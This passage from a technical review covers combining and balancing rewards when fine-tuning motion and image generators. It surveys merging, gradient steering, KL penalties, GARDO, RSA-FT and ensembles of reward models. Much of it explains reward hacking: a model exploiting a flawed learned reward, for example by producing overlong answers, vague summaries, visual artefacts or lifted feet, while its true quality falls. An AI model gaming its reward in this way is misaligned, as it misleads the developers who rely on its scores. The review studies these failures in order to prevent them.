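Merging can also help when each copy has already learned from several rewards. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the image generator FLUX.2-dev with rewards for human preference, for including what the prompt asks for and for leaving out unwanted additions. The second version's reward also penalized known faults such as garbled text. With Gemini-3.5-flash as judge, the two versions beat the original in 64.2% and 63.5% of comparisons, and an equal-weight merge of them won 66.0%. Merging two checkpoints from the same run reached only 64.4%, so much of the benefit seems to come from combining different rewards.

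In live, blind votes by users of the Arena website, the merged model scored 1202 points, against 1190 for the first version and 1133 for the original. The 12-point lead over the first version is within the margin of error of about 13 points. Ban and colleagues also used only one random seed.

None of these tests involved a text-to-motion generator. Testing one would take fairly little compute, because most motion generators are small. The lottery comparison would be a sensible first check, since it needs only the scores of the separate copies.

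### Steering each step of generation

In ReAlign, Weng and colleagues add the gradient of a reward to the motion at every denoising step:

$$x_{t-1}=(\text{ordinary denoising step})+\nabla R(x_t,c),\qquad R=\mu R_{\text{text}}+\eta R_{\text{motion}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy motion at step $t$, and the gradient $\nabla R$ points in the direction in which a small change to the motion raises the reward fastest. The user can choose new values of $\mu$ and $\eta$ for every motion. The goal is to sample from a distribution proportional to $p(x\mid c)\,e^{R(x,c)}$, where $p$ is the generator's own distribution. This distribution has the same form as the ideal policy under a KL penalty, so steering is meant to do during generation what fine-tuning does in advance.

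The match is only approximate. In the derivation, a factor that depends on the noise level multiplies the gradient. Weng and colleagues removed this factor to make sampling more stable, so the formula no longer guarantees the intended distribution.

A normal reward model would work poorly here because it has only learned from clean motions, and early in the process the motion is mostly noise. Weng and colleagues trained theirs on motions with different amounts of noise and gave it the step number as an input. Without this training, Top-1 R-Precision on the diffusion model MLD was 0.556 instead of 0.567, and FID was 0.199 instead of 0.195. The text reward is the usual embedding similarity. The motion reward compares the generated motion with the training recording that best matches the prompt. Unlike MotionRL's quality reward, it works for prompts without a recording of their own, but it can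 pull the motion towards the wrong action if the search picks a poor match.

The same reward model improved several generators on HumanML3D without changing them:

| Generator | Top-1 R-Precision | With ReAlign | FID | With ReAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MotionDiffuse | 0.491 | 0.534 | 0.630 | 0.370 |
| MLD | 0.481 | 0.567 | 0.473 | 0.195 |
| MLD++ | 0.548 | 0.572 | 0.073 | 0.055 |

Tan and colleagues used ReAlign's reward to fine-tune MLD, which raised top-1 R-Precision by 0.077 and lowered FID by 0.318. Steering MLD with the text reward alone raised R-Precision by 0.087 and lowered FID by 0.261. The comparison is rough, and the two papers report slightly different starting scores for MLD, but steering seems to achieve gains of a similar size to fine-tuning.

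Steering makes every motion slower to generate. When Cheng and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion with reward gradients, each image took 121.58 seconds instead of 5.46. With equal weights, the text-match score was only −0.08. ReAlign should add much less time, because its reward model scores the noisy motion directly and motions contain far less data than images. Like back-propagation, steering needs a differentiable reward and doesn't transfer directly to token-by-token models.

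### Cost and control compared

Staged training and steering have both produced results on text-to-motion generators. The evidence for giving a model the reward weights as an input comes from a motion tracker and from image and video models. The evidence for merging models comes from language, image and video models and from a simulated humanoid.

| Approach | Training cost | Control afterwards | Main ways it can fail |
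|---|---|---|---|
| Stages | One run per stage, plus any human labels | None without more training | A later stage undoes an earlier one |
| Weights as input | One harder run | Any balance, at once | Worse results than a model trained for one balance |
| Merging | One run per reward | Any balance, by averaging again | Copies drift apart, and the merged model does worse than a lottery |
| Steering | A reward model, but no generator training | New weights for each motion | Slow generation, and a bad gradient can spoil any step |

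## What goes wrong when a learned reward is optimised too hard?

Fine-tuning pushes a generator towards motions that score well, however the rewards are balanced. But a trained reward model is only reliable for motions similar to those it learned from. Higher scores usually mean better motions at first, but past some point the scores keep rising while the motions stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

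### How selection favours errors

A reward model's score for a motion equals the motion's true quality plus an error. The error can be positive or negative, but the highest-scoring motion in a batch probably has a positive error, because overrated motions are more likely to rank first. This error tends to be larger in larger batches.

Suppose a motion's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two are independent, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring of 10 motions then scores 2.18 on average, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 scores 4.58. On average, half of each score is error, so choosing from more motions raises true quality but also raises the amount by which the score is too high.

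Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show why. With quality $X$ and error $Z$ of this kind, the expected quality of a motion with score $s$ is a fixed share of the score:

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid s]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,s$$

So this kind of noise explains disappointing gains, but it can't explain why quality would fall.

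Quality falls only if the reward model makes larger errors on unusual motions. Suppose it scores 999 motions in 1,000 exactly right, but gives a score of 10 to the remaining one, a strange motion with a quality of −3. A batch of 10 rarely contains a strange motion, but a batch of 1,000 contains at least one 63% of the time, and selecting the highest-scoring motion then always picks a strange one.

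| Candidates | Winner's score, noise only | Winner's quality, noise only | Winner's score, rare strange motions | Winner's quality, rare strange motions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.62 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.22 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 7.51 | −0.71 |

When a reward model overrates rare, strange motions, it looks almost perfect in an ordinary accuracy test, but picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 motions gives worse results than picking one at random. Reinforcement learning can make this worse because each update makes high-scoring motions more likely, so a motion that was one in a thousand can become common.

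Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length itself. Fine-tuning then produces answers far longer than any in that data, and the extra length no longer improves them.

### The measurements in language models

Measuring over-optimisation requires many judgements of true quality, which are expensive to get from people. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to generate 100,000 comparisons between answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's answers.

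They tried PPO and a simpler method, best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each method had moved from the initial policy by $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so $d$ is about 1.18 for 10 answers and 2.43 for 1,000. The gold reward, counted from the initial policy's average, followed these curves:

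$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. A larger $\alpha$ means faster gains, and a larger $\beta$ means an earlier decline.

For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, where the slope $\alpha-2\beta d$ is zero, and its maximum is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, for example, the gold reward peaks at 1 when $d=2$, which corresponds to about 148 answers. It falls to 0.75 at $d=3$ and to zero at $d=4$. Halving $\beta$ would double both the value of $d$ at the peak and the maximum reward. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$.

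Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they could withstand more optimisation. More data also helped. Quadrupling it made a substantial difference, but training four times on the same data didn't help. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The 2,216 motion preferences that Sheng and colleagues collected are close to that threshold, though a threshold for text may not apply to motion.

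A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide for another.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended these results to DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. It found that the reinforcement learning formula still fits, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate the problem. So skipping the reward model, as Sheng and colleagues did with DPO, doesn't remove the risk of over-optimisation.

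Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true reward among answers, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning behind the second term is simple. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the data reveal nothing about the rest. The policy can therefore do no better than picking the best of about $2pM$ answers, and the best of $N$ draws from a bell curve grows only like $\sqrt{2\log N}$.

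Extra data therefore raises the ceiling slowly. With $p=1$, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it from about $4.2\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$. Moving the policy more than roughly $\log(pM)$ in KL from the reference model brings no further benefit, so the safe KL budget also grows slowly with the data.

It is unrealistic to assume that comparisons give no information about other answers, because reward models do generalise. Still, the predicted shape fitted well in tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so that experiment can't really separate the two logarithmic forms. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy. Like Gao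 and colleagues, they also used a gold model in place of people. If a gold model and its proxies miss the same flaws, these curves understate the problem.

### What over-optimisation looks like in images

In image generators, the damage is often visible. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write words correctly in images, using GRPO without a KL penalty. Spelling accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.93, but the images became noisy, with blurred backgrounds and visual artefacts. Their score on HPSv3, a human-preference model not used in training, fell from 9.70 to 8.11. *GARDO* also lists extreme saturation as a known way to get high scores without making images look better. When HPSv2, a learned preference score, was the reward for another generator, GRPO added unnecessary and sometimes unwanted detail.

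A reward model overrates the strange motions, but in the spelling example the words really were spelled better. The spelling reward did not measure the background, so over-optimisation can occur even when a reward is accurate about the one thing it measures.

Over-optimisation also commonly makes images for the same prompt too similar. He and colleagues measured diversity as the average distance between images in the feature space of DINOv3, a vision model, and found that it fell from 21.84 to 15.6 when they trained on GenEval. *Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also reports repeated structures, exaggerated local patterns and collapse onto a few kinds of image.

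Yan and colleagues attribute over-optimisation to giving every denoising step the same final reward. Early steps contain mostly noise and have little connection to that reward, while late steps can only exaggerate details. Their method therefore optimises the preference reward only in the middle steps. This may explain some of the damage in diffusion models, but it can't be the root cause, because Gao and colleagues also found over-optimisation with best-of-n sampling, which doesn't train the generator.

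### What is documented for motion

There is little evidence from motion generation. The most detailed comes from the MotionCritic run in *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions*. The generator in that run takes an action label as input, not a sentence.

Between steps 600 and 700, the run's MotionCritic score kept rising while FID and action accuracy got worse, which is the typical pattern of over-optimisation. Between steps 700 and 800, the MotionCritic score fell too. A generator that was successfully exploiting the reward should have kept its score, so the last 100 steps look more like unstable training.

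A measure of physically implausible foot contact had begun to worsen earlier, rising from 0.00095 at the start to 0.0013 at step 600 and 0.0017 at step 700. Human ratings kept improving, though, so viewers either didn't notice or cared more about other improvements. The run shows no clear loss of diversity. Variation among motions for the same action rose from 2.15 at the start to 2.43 at step 700 and 3.04 at step 800, although some of the late increase may come from motions that no longer show the right action.

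In *EasyTune*, Tan, Weng and colleagues (2026) describe examples of reward hacking in text-to-motion generation, in which a figure keeps a foot lifted or merges actions that should follow one another. Merged actions are a plausible result of rewarding the similarity between two embeddings, since one vector for the whole clip may preserve which actions occur better than their order. Over-optimisation also occurred in Sheng and colleagues' run, where the reward rose sharply as the policy drifted towards unlikely codes. These examples show that over-optimisation happens in motion generation, but not how far a typical motion reward can be optimised before quality falls.

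### Early stopping and the KL penalty

Apart from adding more rewards, the simplest remedy is to stop training early. Developers save copies of the generator during training, evaluate them with a measure that isn't part of the reward, and keep the best one. Judged by either FID or action accuracy, the MotionCritic run should have stopped by step 600. Early stopping requires little beyond the evaluations, but it works only if the measure can detect the damage. The loss of action accuracy in that run, for instance, would not have shown up in the human ratings.

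A KL penalty helps keep the fine-tuned model close to the reference model, because the reward model is more likely to be reliable on samples like those the reference model generates. The similarity term in Tan and colleagues' weighted sum for *MotionRFT* serves a similar purpose. The KL penalty adds some computation because the frozen reference model must also be run on the generated samples.

Gao and colleagues found that, at any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without the KL penalty. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as early stopping would. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings, and they tested only language models.

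One of He and colleagues' image experiments is consistent with this. They used DiffusionNFT, a different reinforcement learning algorithm, to train on GenEval with a KL penalty. Between 400 and 1,200 steps, the GenEval score rose from 0.72 to 0.90, but HPSv3 fell from 11.51 to 10.04 despite the penalty. Without a penalty, GenEval reached 0.94 after just 400 steps, but HPSv3 was down to 5.66.

### Why a KL penalty also slows real improvement

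A KL penalty discourages any change from the reference model, good or bad. Under the formula for the ideal policy, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, a reward that is higher by 1 multiplies a motion's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model produces a clumsy straight walk 100 times as often as the correct diagonal walk, and the diagonal walk's reward is higher by 1. With $\beta=0.5$, fine-tuning multiplies the odds of the diagonal walk by 7.4, so the clumsy walk is still about 14 times as likely. With $\beta=0.1$, the diagonal walk becomes about 220 times as likely as the clumsy one. But a weaker penalty would increase the odds of a bad motion that the reward model overrated by 1 just as much, because the formula depends only on the score and not on whether the score is correct.

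The penalty also grows stronger as training proceeds. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that many fine-tuning methods for diffusion and flow models share a basic update. One part pushes the model towards higher reward, and another pulls it back in proportion to how far its predictions have moved from the reference model's. When the two parts cancel out, learning stops, even if the reward is accurate and better samples exist.

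He et al. show the downside with a counting task. They trained an image generator on prompts for one to nine objects, then tested it on prompts for ten, which the original model almost never drew correctly.

| Training | Accuracy on 1–9 objects | Accuracy on 10 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| KL penalty, $\beta=0.04$ | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| KL penalty, $\beta=0.01$ | 0.56 | 0.27 |
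| No penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 |

Counting is something a program can check fairly reliably, so most of the lost accuracy represents real improvement that the penalty held back.

### GARDO: penalising only suspicious samples

GARDO tries to keep the protection of a KL penalty without most of its cost. It applies the penalty only to samples whose reward looks suspiciously high compared with the scores from two other reward models. For each sample, it calculates

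$$U(x)=w(\tilde R(x))-\tfrac12\big[w(\hat R_1(x))+w(\hat R_2(x))\big]$$

where $\tilde R$ is the reward in training, $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the other two models' scores, and $w$ is the share of the batch that the sample beats on a given score. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 40% and 30% on the other two gets $U=0.60$. If it beats 90% and 80% on them, $U$ is only 0.10. At the start of training, GARDO penalises the 10% of samples with the highest values, and it adjusts this share as training continues.

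GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current policy at least once every 100 updates, so the pull towards the original model doesn't keep growing. To preserve variety, it multiplies each positive advantage by the sample's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group. If two good images have the same advantage but distances of 0.1 and 0.4, the more unusual one gets four times the weight. Negative advantages stay unchanged, so a bad image's weight doesn't depend on how unusual it is.

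He et al. also stopped dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. That division can magnify noise when all the rewards are similar. The table shows their results after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.6 |
| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.91 |
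| The same, with a KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.5 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.1 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

GARDO reached the same GenEval score as training without a penalty and avoided most of the damage. But its HPSv3 and PickScore results were still slightly below the original model's, so it reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. The ordinary KL penalty gave better scores on both, but a much lower GenEval score. The rise in diversity is less impressive because DINOv3 supplies both the distances used in training and the diversity score.

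Replacing the reference model has a drawback too, because many small, permitted changes to the model can add up to a large one. When He and colleagues extended GARDO's spelling run from 600 to 1,400 steps, spelling accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, but the HPSv3 preference score fell from 9.75 to 9.51.

The two extra reward models are small, and He and colleagues describe their overhead as negligible for images but are less sure about video. For motion, the harder problem would be finding reward models that make different mistakes. If they all overrate the same motion, $U$ stays low and GARDO applies no penalty.

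### RSA-FT: smoothing the reward

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image make a classifier give the wrong answer. Back-propagation follows the direction that raises the score fastest, and that direction may lead to a narrow spike in the reward instead of a better image. Their method, RSA-FT, therefore uses the lowest reward within a small distance $\rho$ of each image:

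$$\tilde r(x)=\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}r(x+\delta)\;\approx\; r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\lVert\nabla r(x)\rVert}\right)$$

Suppose one image scores 0.9 but drops to 0.3 after a tiny change, while another scores 0.7 and drops only to 0.65. The ordinary reward ranks the first image higher, and the smoothed reward ranks the second higher. In practice, RSA-FT moves the image one small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest and uses the gradient at that point. It makes a similar small change to the generator's parameters. The reward model needs no retraining.

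To test the idea, Kim and Sim tracked the sharpness of the reward while fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5. Sharpness was negatively correlated with scores from two other preference models, PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). This supports the idea only weakly, because sharpness and quality could both change during training without one causing the other.

The fine-tuning results are stronger evidence. Kim and Sim added RSA-FT to four back-propagation methods that all used HPSv2 as the reward. The table shows scores on DrawBench, a standard set of prompts.

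| Method | HPSv2.1 | HPSv2.1 with RSA-FT | PickScore | PickScore with RSA-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 24.02 | – | 21.02 | – |
| DRaFT-LV | 25.59 | 26.67 | 20.96 | 21.12 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 | 29.59 | 20.98 | 21.51 |
| ReFL | 31.08 | 31.67 | 21.57 | 21.70 |
| DRTune | 30.63 | 31.16 | 21.34 | 21.52 |

DRaFT-LV and AlignProp show mild over-optimisation, since the training reward rose while PickScore fell slightly. With RSA-FT, both scores rose for every method. If RSA-FT only prevented exploitation, one would expect the training reward to rise less. It rose more, so RSA-FT probably also improves the optimisation itself, especially for AlignProp. The gains are small for ReFL and DRTune, which were already effective.

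RSA-FT doesn't reliably keep the generator closer to the original either. It reduced the FID between the fine-tuned and original models' images from 76.36 to 48.70 for ReFL, but raised it from 88.82 to 92.92 for DRTune. A study with 17 raters favoured RSA-FT, though Kim and Sim say it was too small to be conclusive. They give no figure for the added training time, but each of the two small changes requires computing an extra gradient.

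RSA-FT could suit diffusion-based motion generators, which can already learn by back-propagation. The MotionCritic paper reports that its scores don't change smoothly as a motion changes, which is the problem RSA-FT is meant to address. $\rho$ would still need tuning for motion, because if it were too large, the smoothed reward might not penalise small but visible faults such as a slipping foot.

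### Updating the reward model

These remedies leave the reward model unchanged. Another option is to pause fine-tuning periodically, collect new human judgements of the current policy's samples, and retrain the reward model on them. Strange samples that the old reward model scored highly then become training data.

Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If $k$ equal rounds cover a total distance $d$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in each round, the final gold reward is

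$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.25$ and $d=4$, a single round gives 2.61 and four rounds give 4.00. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and the pattern can't continue for arbitrarily many rounds because the formula fails at very short distances. Each round also needs new human labels. Tencent's team collected judgements of its own model's motions before DPO, but it would need to collect more after Flow-GRPO to catch any faults introduced by that later training.

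## Do several rewards guard against the exploitation of any one?

A trick that raises the score from one reward model may not raise the score from another. If a generator learns that a lifted foot raises its text score, a preference model should give the odd pose a lower score, and the total may not rise. This is a reason to use several rewards even if only one goal matters, but it holds only if the reward models make different mistakes.

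Suppose three preference models score a good diagonal walk and two bad motions:

| Motion | True quality | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good walk | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.9 |
| Bad motion that fools Model 1 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.67 | −0.1 |
| Bad motion that fools all three | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.00 | 1.9 |

Ranking by mean score puts the good walk above the motion that fools only Model 1. If Model 1 had scored that motion 4.0, the motion's mean would be 1.33 and it would rank above the good walk, but ranking by lowest score would still put it below. Neither rule catches the motion that fools all three models, and its scores are as close together as the good walk's.

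Such agreement makes the combined score look more certain. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score that is higher by 1 means odds of 2.7 to 1 that people prefer the motion, or 73%. If three models each give the motion that advantage based on independent evidence, the odds multiply to 20 to 1, or 95%. If they all learned the same mistake from similar data, their agreement adds no evidence, but adding their scores still implies odds of 20 to 1. The summed reward is the same in both cases, so fine-tuning responds to it in the same way. Adding three identical rewards triples every difference between motions, which has the same effect as dividing the strength of the KL penalty by three.

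### What correlated reward models are worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for the error of an average:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Here $J$ is the number of reward models, $\sigma^2$ the variance of each one's error and $\rho$ the average correlation between their errors. Four models with independent errors cut the variance to $0.25\sigma^2$. With a correlation of 0.5, four models cut it only to $0.625\sigma^2$, the equivalent of 1.6 independent models. Even an unlimited number of models with that correlation would reduce the variance no more than two independent ones.

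Correlations of this size do occur. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models as judges and found an average error correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. Choosing more accurate judges may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

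Afrin and Shihab also prove that comparing reward models with each other cannot reveal an error they all share. If every model scores a motion 2 points too high, the scores are the same as if the motion really were 2 points better. Only outside evidence, such as a human judgement, can distinguish the two cases.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a similar result for the fine-tuned policy. Averaging more reward models from the same source brings the ideal policy closer to the one that the average reward model from that source would produce. Independent errors shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of models, but any bias the models share remains.

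### Ensembles for language models

The early tests of this idea used ensembles, in which several reward models score the same thing. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger gold model stood in for people. In some runs, Coste and colleagues also flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. They compared the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

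$$R=\bar r-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, the motion that fools only Model 1 gets 0.22 instead of its mean of 0.67.

They then picked the best of up to 12,500 answers. Ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The mean still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy, while the two more cautious rules did not. With PPO, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably hurt performance.

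The advantage of cautious rules is less clear in a later test. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to pick the best of 32 answers to each mathematics problem. Neither using the lowest score nor penalizing disagreement clearly beat taking the mean. But the generator solved only 3% of the problems, so the test could easily have missed a difference.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic about ensembles. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and turned each one into five reward models for each task. The 25 reward models for a given size and task were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when one of them picked the best of many answers, reward models built on the same pretrained model also overrated that answer, much more than the others did. So many of their shared errors came from pretraining.

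Ensembles worked better when their reward models were built on different pretrained models. With the largest reward models, the summaries chosen by such an ensemble beat the original model's summaries 90% of the time, as scored by a still larger reward model. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble built on one pretrained model and 85.3% for a single reward model.

Even the more varied ensembles had faults in common. After reinforcement learning, about half of an assistant's answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries became twice as long when the reward was for quality, but when it was for factual accuracy they became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that can be wrong.

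Bradley–Terry scores have an arbitrary zero, so one reward model's scores could all be 10 points higher than another's. The minimum would then always come from the lower-scoring model. To correct for this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pulls the scores towards zero. Taking the minimum of MotionCritic and another preference score would require a similar correction.

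### Adding a different kind of reward for images

Rewards for different goals should make more varied mistakes than five versions of the same reward. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, found that combining such rewards helps up to a point. They fine-tuned image generators using PPO with a critic built from the diffusion model. Training on GenEval alone, which checks for the requested objects, often produced the right objects with a bare or missing background. When they added HPS, a human-preference score, the scenes became richer and still contained the right objects.

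The second reward delayed the exploitation and made it milder. The exploitation could still become dominant if training ran long enough, so Liang and colleagues also recommend early stopping. Their evidence is a set of example images, and they give no count of how often the faults occurred.

Training on several rewards also slows progress on each one. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, HPS and CLIP with equal weights gave a GenEval score of 0.924, compared with 0.976 when training on GenEval alone. HPS reached 0.313 instead of 0.364.

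In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) looked for faults that a combination of rewards misses. They fine-tuned the image generator Janus-Pro with HPS, with an object detector, with both, and with a model that judges whether an image matches its prompt. HPS led to oversaturated colours, and the detector led to simple scenes with the object in the centre. But duplicated limbs, distorted tennis rackets and merged bodies appeared in every run, including the one that combined HPS and the detector.

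To see why, they collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with such faults, and checked which image each reward scored higher.

| Reward | Prefers the clean image | Tie | Prefers the faulty image |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

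HPS did little better than chance, and the detector usually gave both images the same score, so adding the two rewards gives almost no protection against these faults. Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward, which uses a vision-language model to judge whether an image contains unrealistic faults, with a prompt they refined on a small set of labelled images.

When the smaller Janus-Pro was fine-tuned with HPS and the detector as rewards, GPT-4o rated the realism of its images at 0.481. Replacing the detector with ArtifactReward raised the rating to 0.576, and using all three rewards gave 0.577. Realism depended far more on what the second reward could detect than on adding a third. However, ArtifactReward lowered the aesthetic ratings, perhaps because the colours became less vivid.

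Reward models may share some blind spots because they are built on the same base model. HPSv2 and PickScore are both fine-tuned versions of CLIP, and the usual aesthetic score relies on CLIP's features. Tamboli and colleagues' majority vote used HPS, PickScore, an aesthetic score and CLIP itself, so it probably gives much less protection than four independent votes would.

### What happens when CLIP is the only reward

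*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* proposes PG-OT, which uses four reward models for images. The paper first checks how often each model predicts which of two images people prefer. CLIP is right 60.3% of the time, HPS 72.9%, ICT 87.6% and HP 88.5%. CLIP and ICT measure text match, while HPS and HP measure human preference. The comparison may favour ICT and HP, because both models and one of the two datasets used in the check come from earlier work by the same lead author.

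The researchers then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on CLIP alone. The table shows the change in each score from the original model.

| Score | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

Up to step 200, the CLIP score rose while the other scores barely fell. After that, both preference scores, HPS and HP, fell. In this case the result supports using several rewards, because the preference scores reflected damage that the CLIP score did not.

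The fall in HP score is more serious than the percentage suggests. A fall of 4.38%, or about 0.03, is roughly 30 times the typical variation between images for the same prompt elsewhere in the paper (about 0.001). The CLIP gain of about 0.02 is no larger than the normal variation between images.

### Does a shared target cause exploitation?

The paper blames exploitation partly on a common loss function:

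$$\mathcal L(x)=C-\sum_k w_kR_k(x)$$

The constant $C$ is meant to be the highest total reward an image can reach, but this maximum varies by prompt, as samples of 50 images for each of 20 prompts confirm. The paper argues that a target set for the highest-scoring prompts is too high for the rest, and that training then pushes their images past the best score they can reach without exploiting the rewards.

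The prompts do differ, but that can't be the cause. $C$ is a constant, so it disappears from the gradient:

$$\nabla\mathcal L=-\sum_k w_k\nabla R_k$$

Training with $C=1$ and $C=1{,}000$ would therefore give the same updates. The problem is that this loss always pushes the score higher, and would do so even if every prompt had the same maximum.

The proof in Appendix C has further gaps. In the proof, an image exploits the reward if it beats every acceptable image on at least one reward and has lower quality than all of them. One step treats any image with a weighted total above the best acceptable total as meeting the first condition, which doesn't follow. If the acceptable images score (1, 0) and (0, 1), their best total with equal weights is 0.5. An image that scores (0.8, 0.8) has a total of 0.8 without exceeding 1 on either reward.

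The proof also has no derivation for its claim that quality falls. If "acceptable" means above a certain quality, every other image is worse by definition. That still wouldn't explain why training leads to unacceptable images instead of better acceptable ones.

Appendix C also assumes that reward models with low accuracy are easier to exploit. The main training run only roughly supports this. The two less accurate models, HPS and CLIP, caused the problems, but HPS did so at step 200 and CLIP, the least accurate, not until step 600.

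### How PG-OT works

PG-OT gives each prompt its own targets:

1. Before training, the original model generates 50 images for each prompt. The reward models score them, and the program keeps the scores on the Pareto front.
2. During training, the program finds new images that are dominated by this front.
3. Optimal transport matches these images to points on the front at the lowest total cost. The cost of a match is the squared distance between the two sets of scores.
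4. Back-propagation changes the generator so that the scores move towards their matched points.

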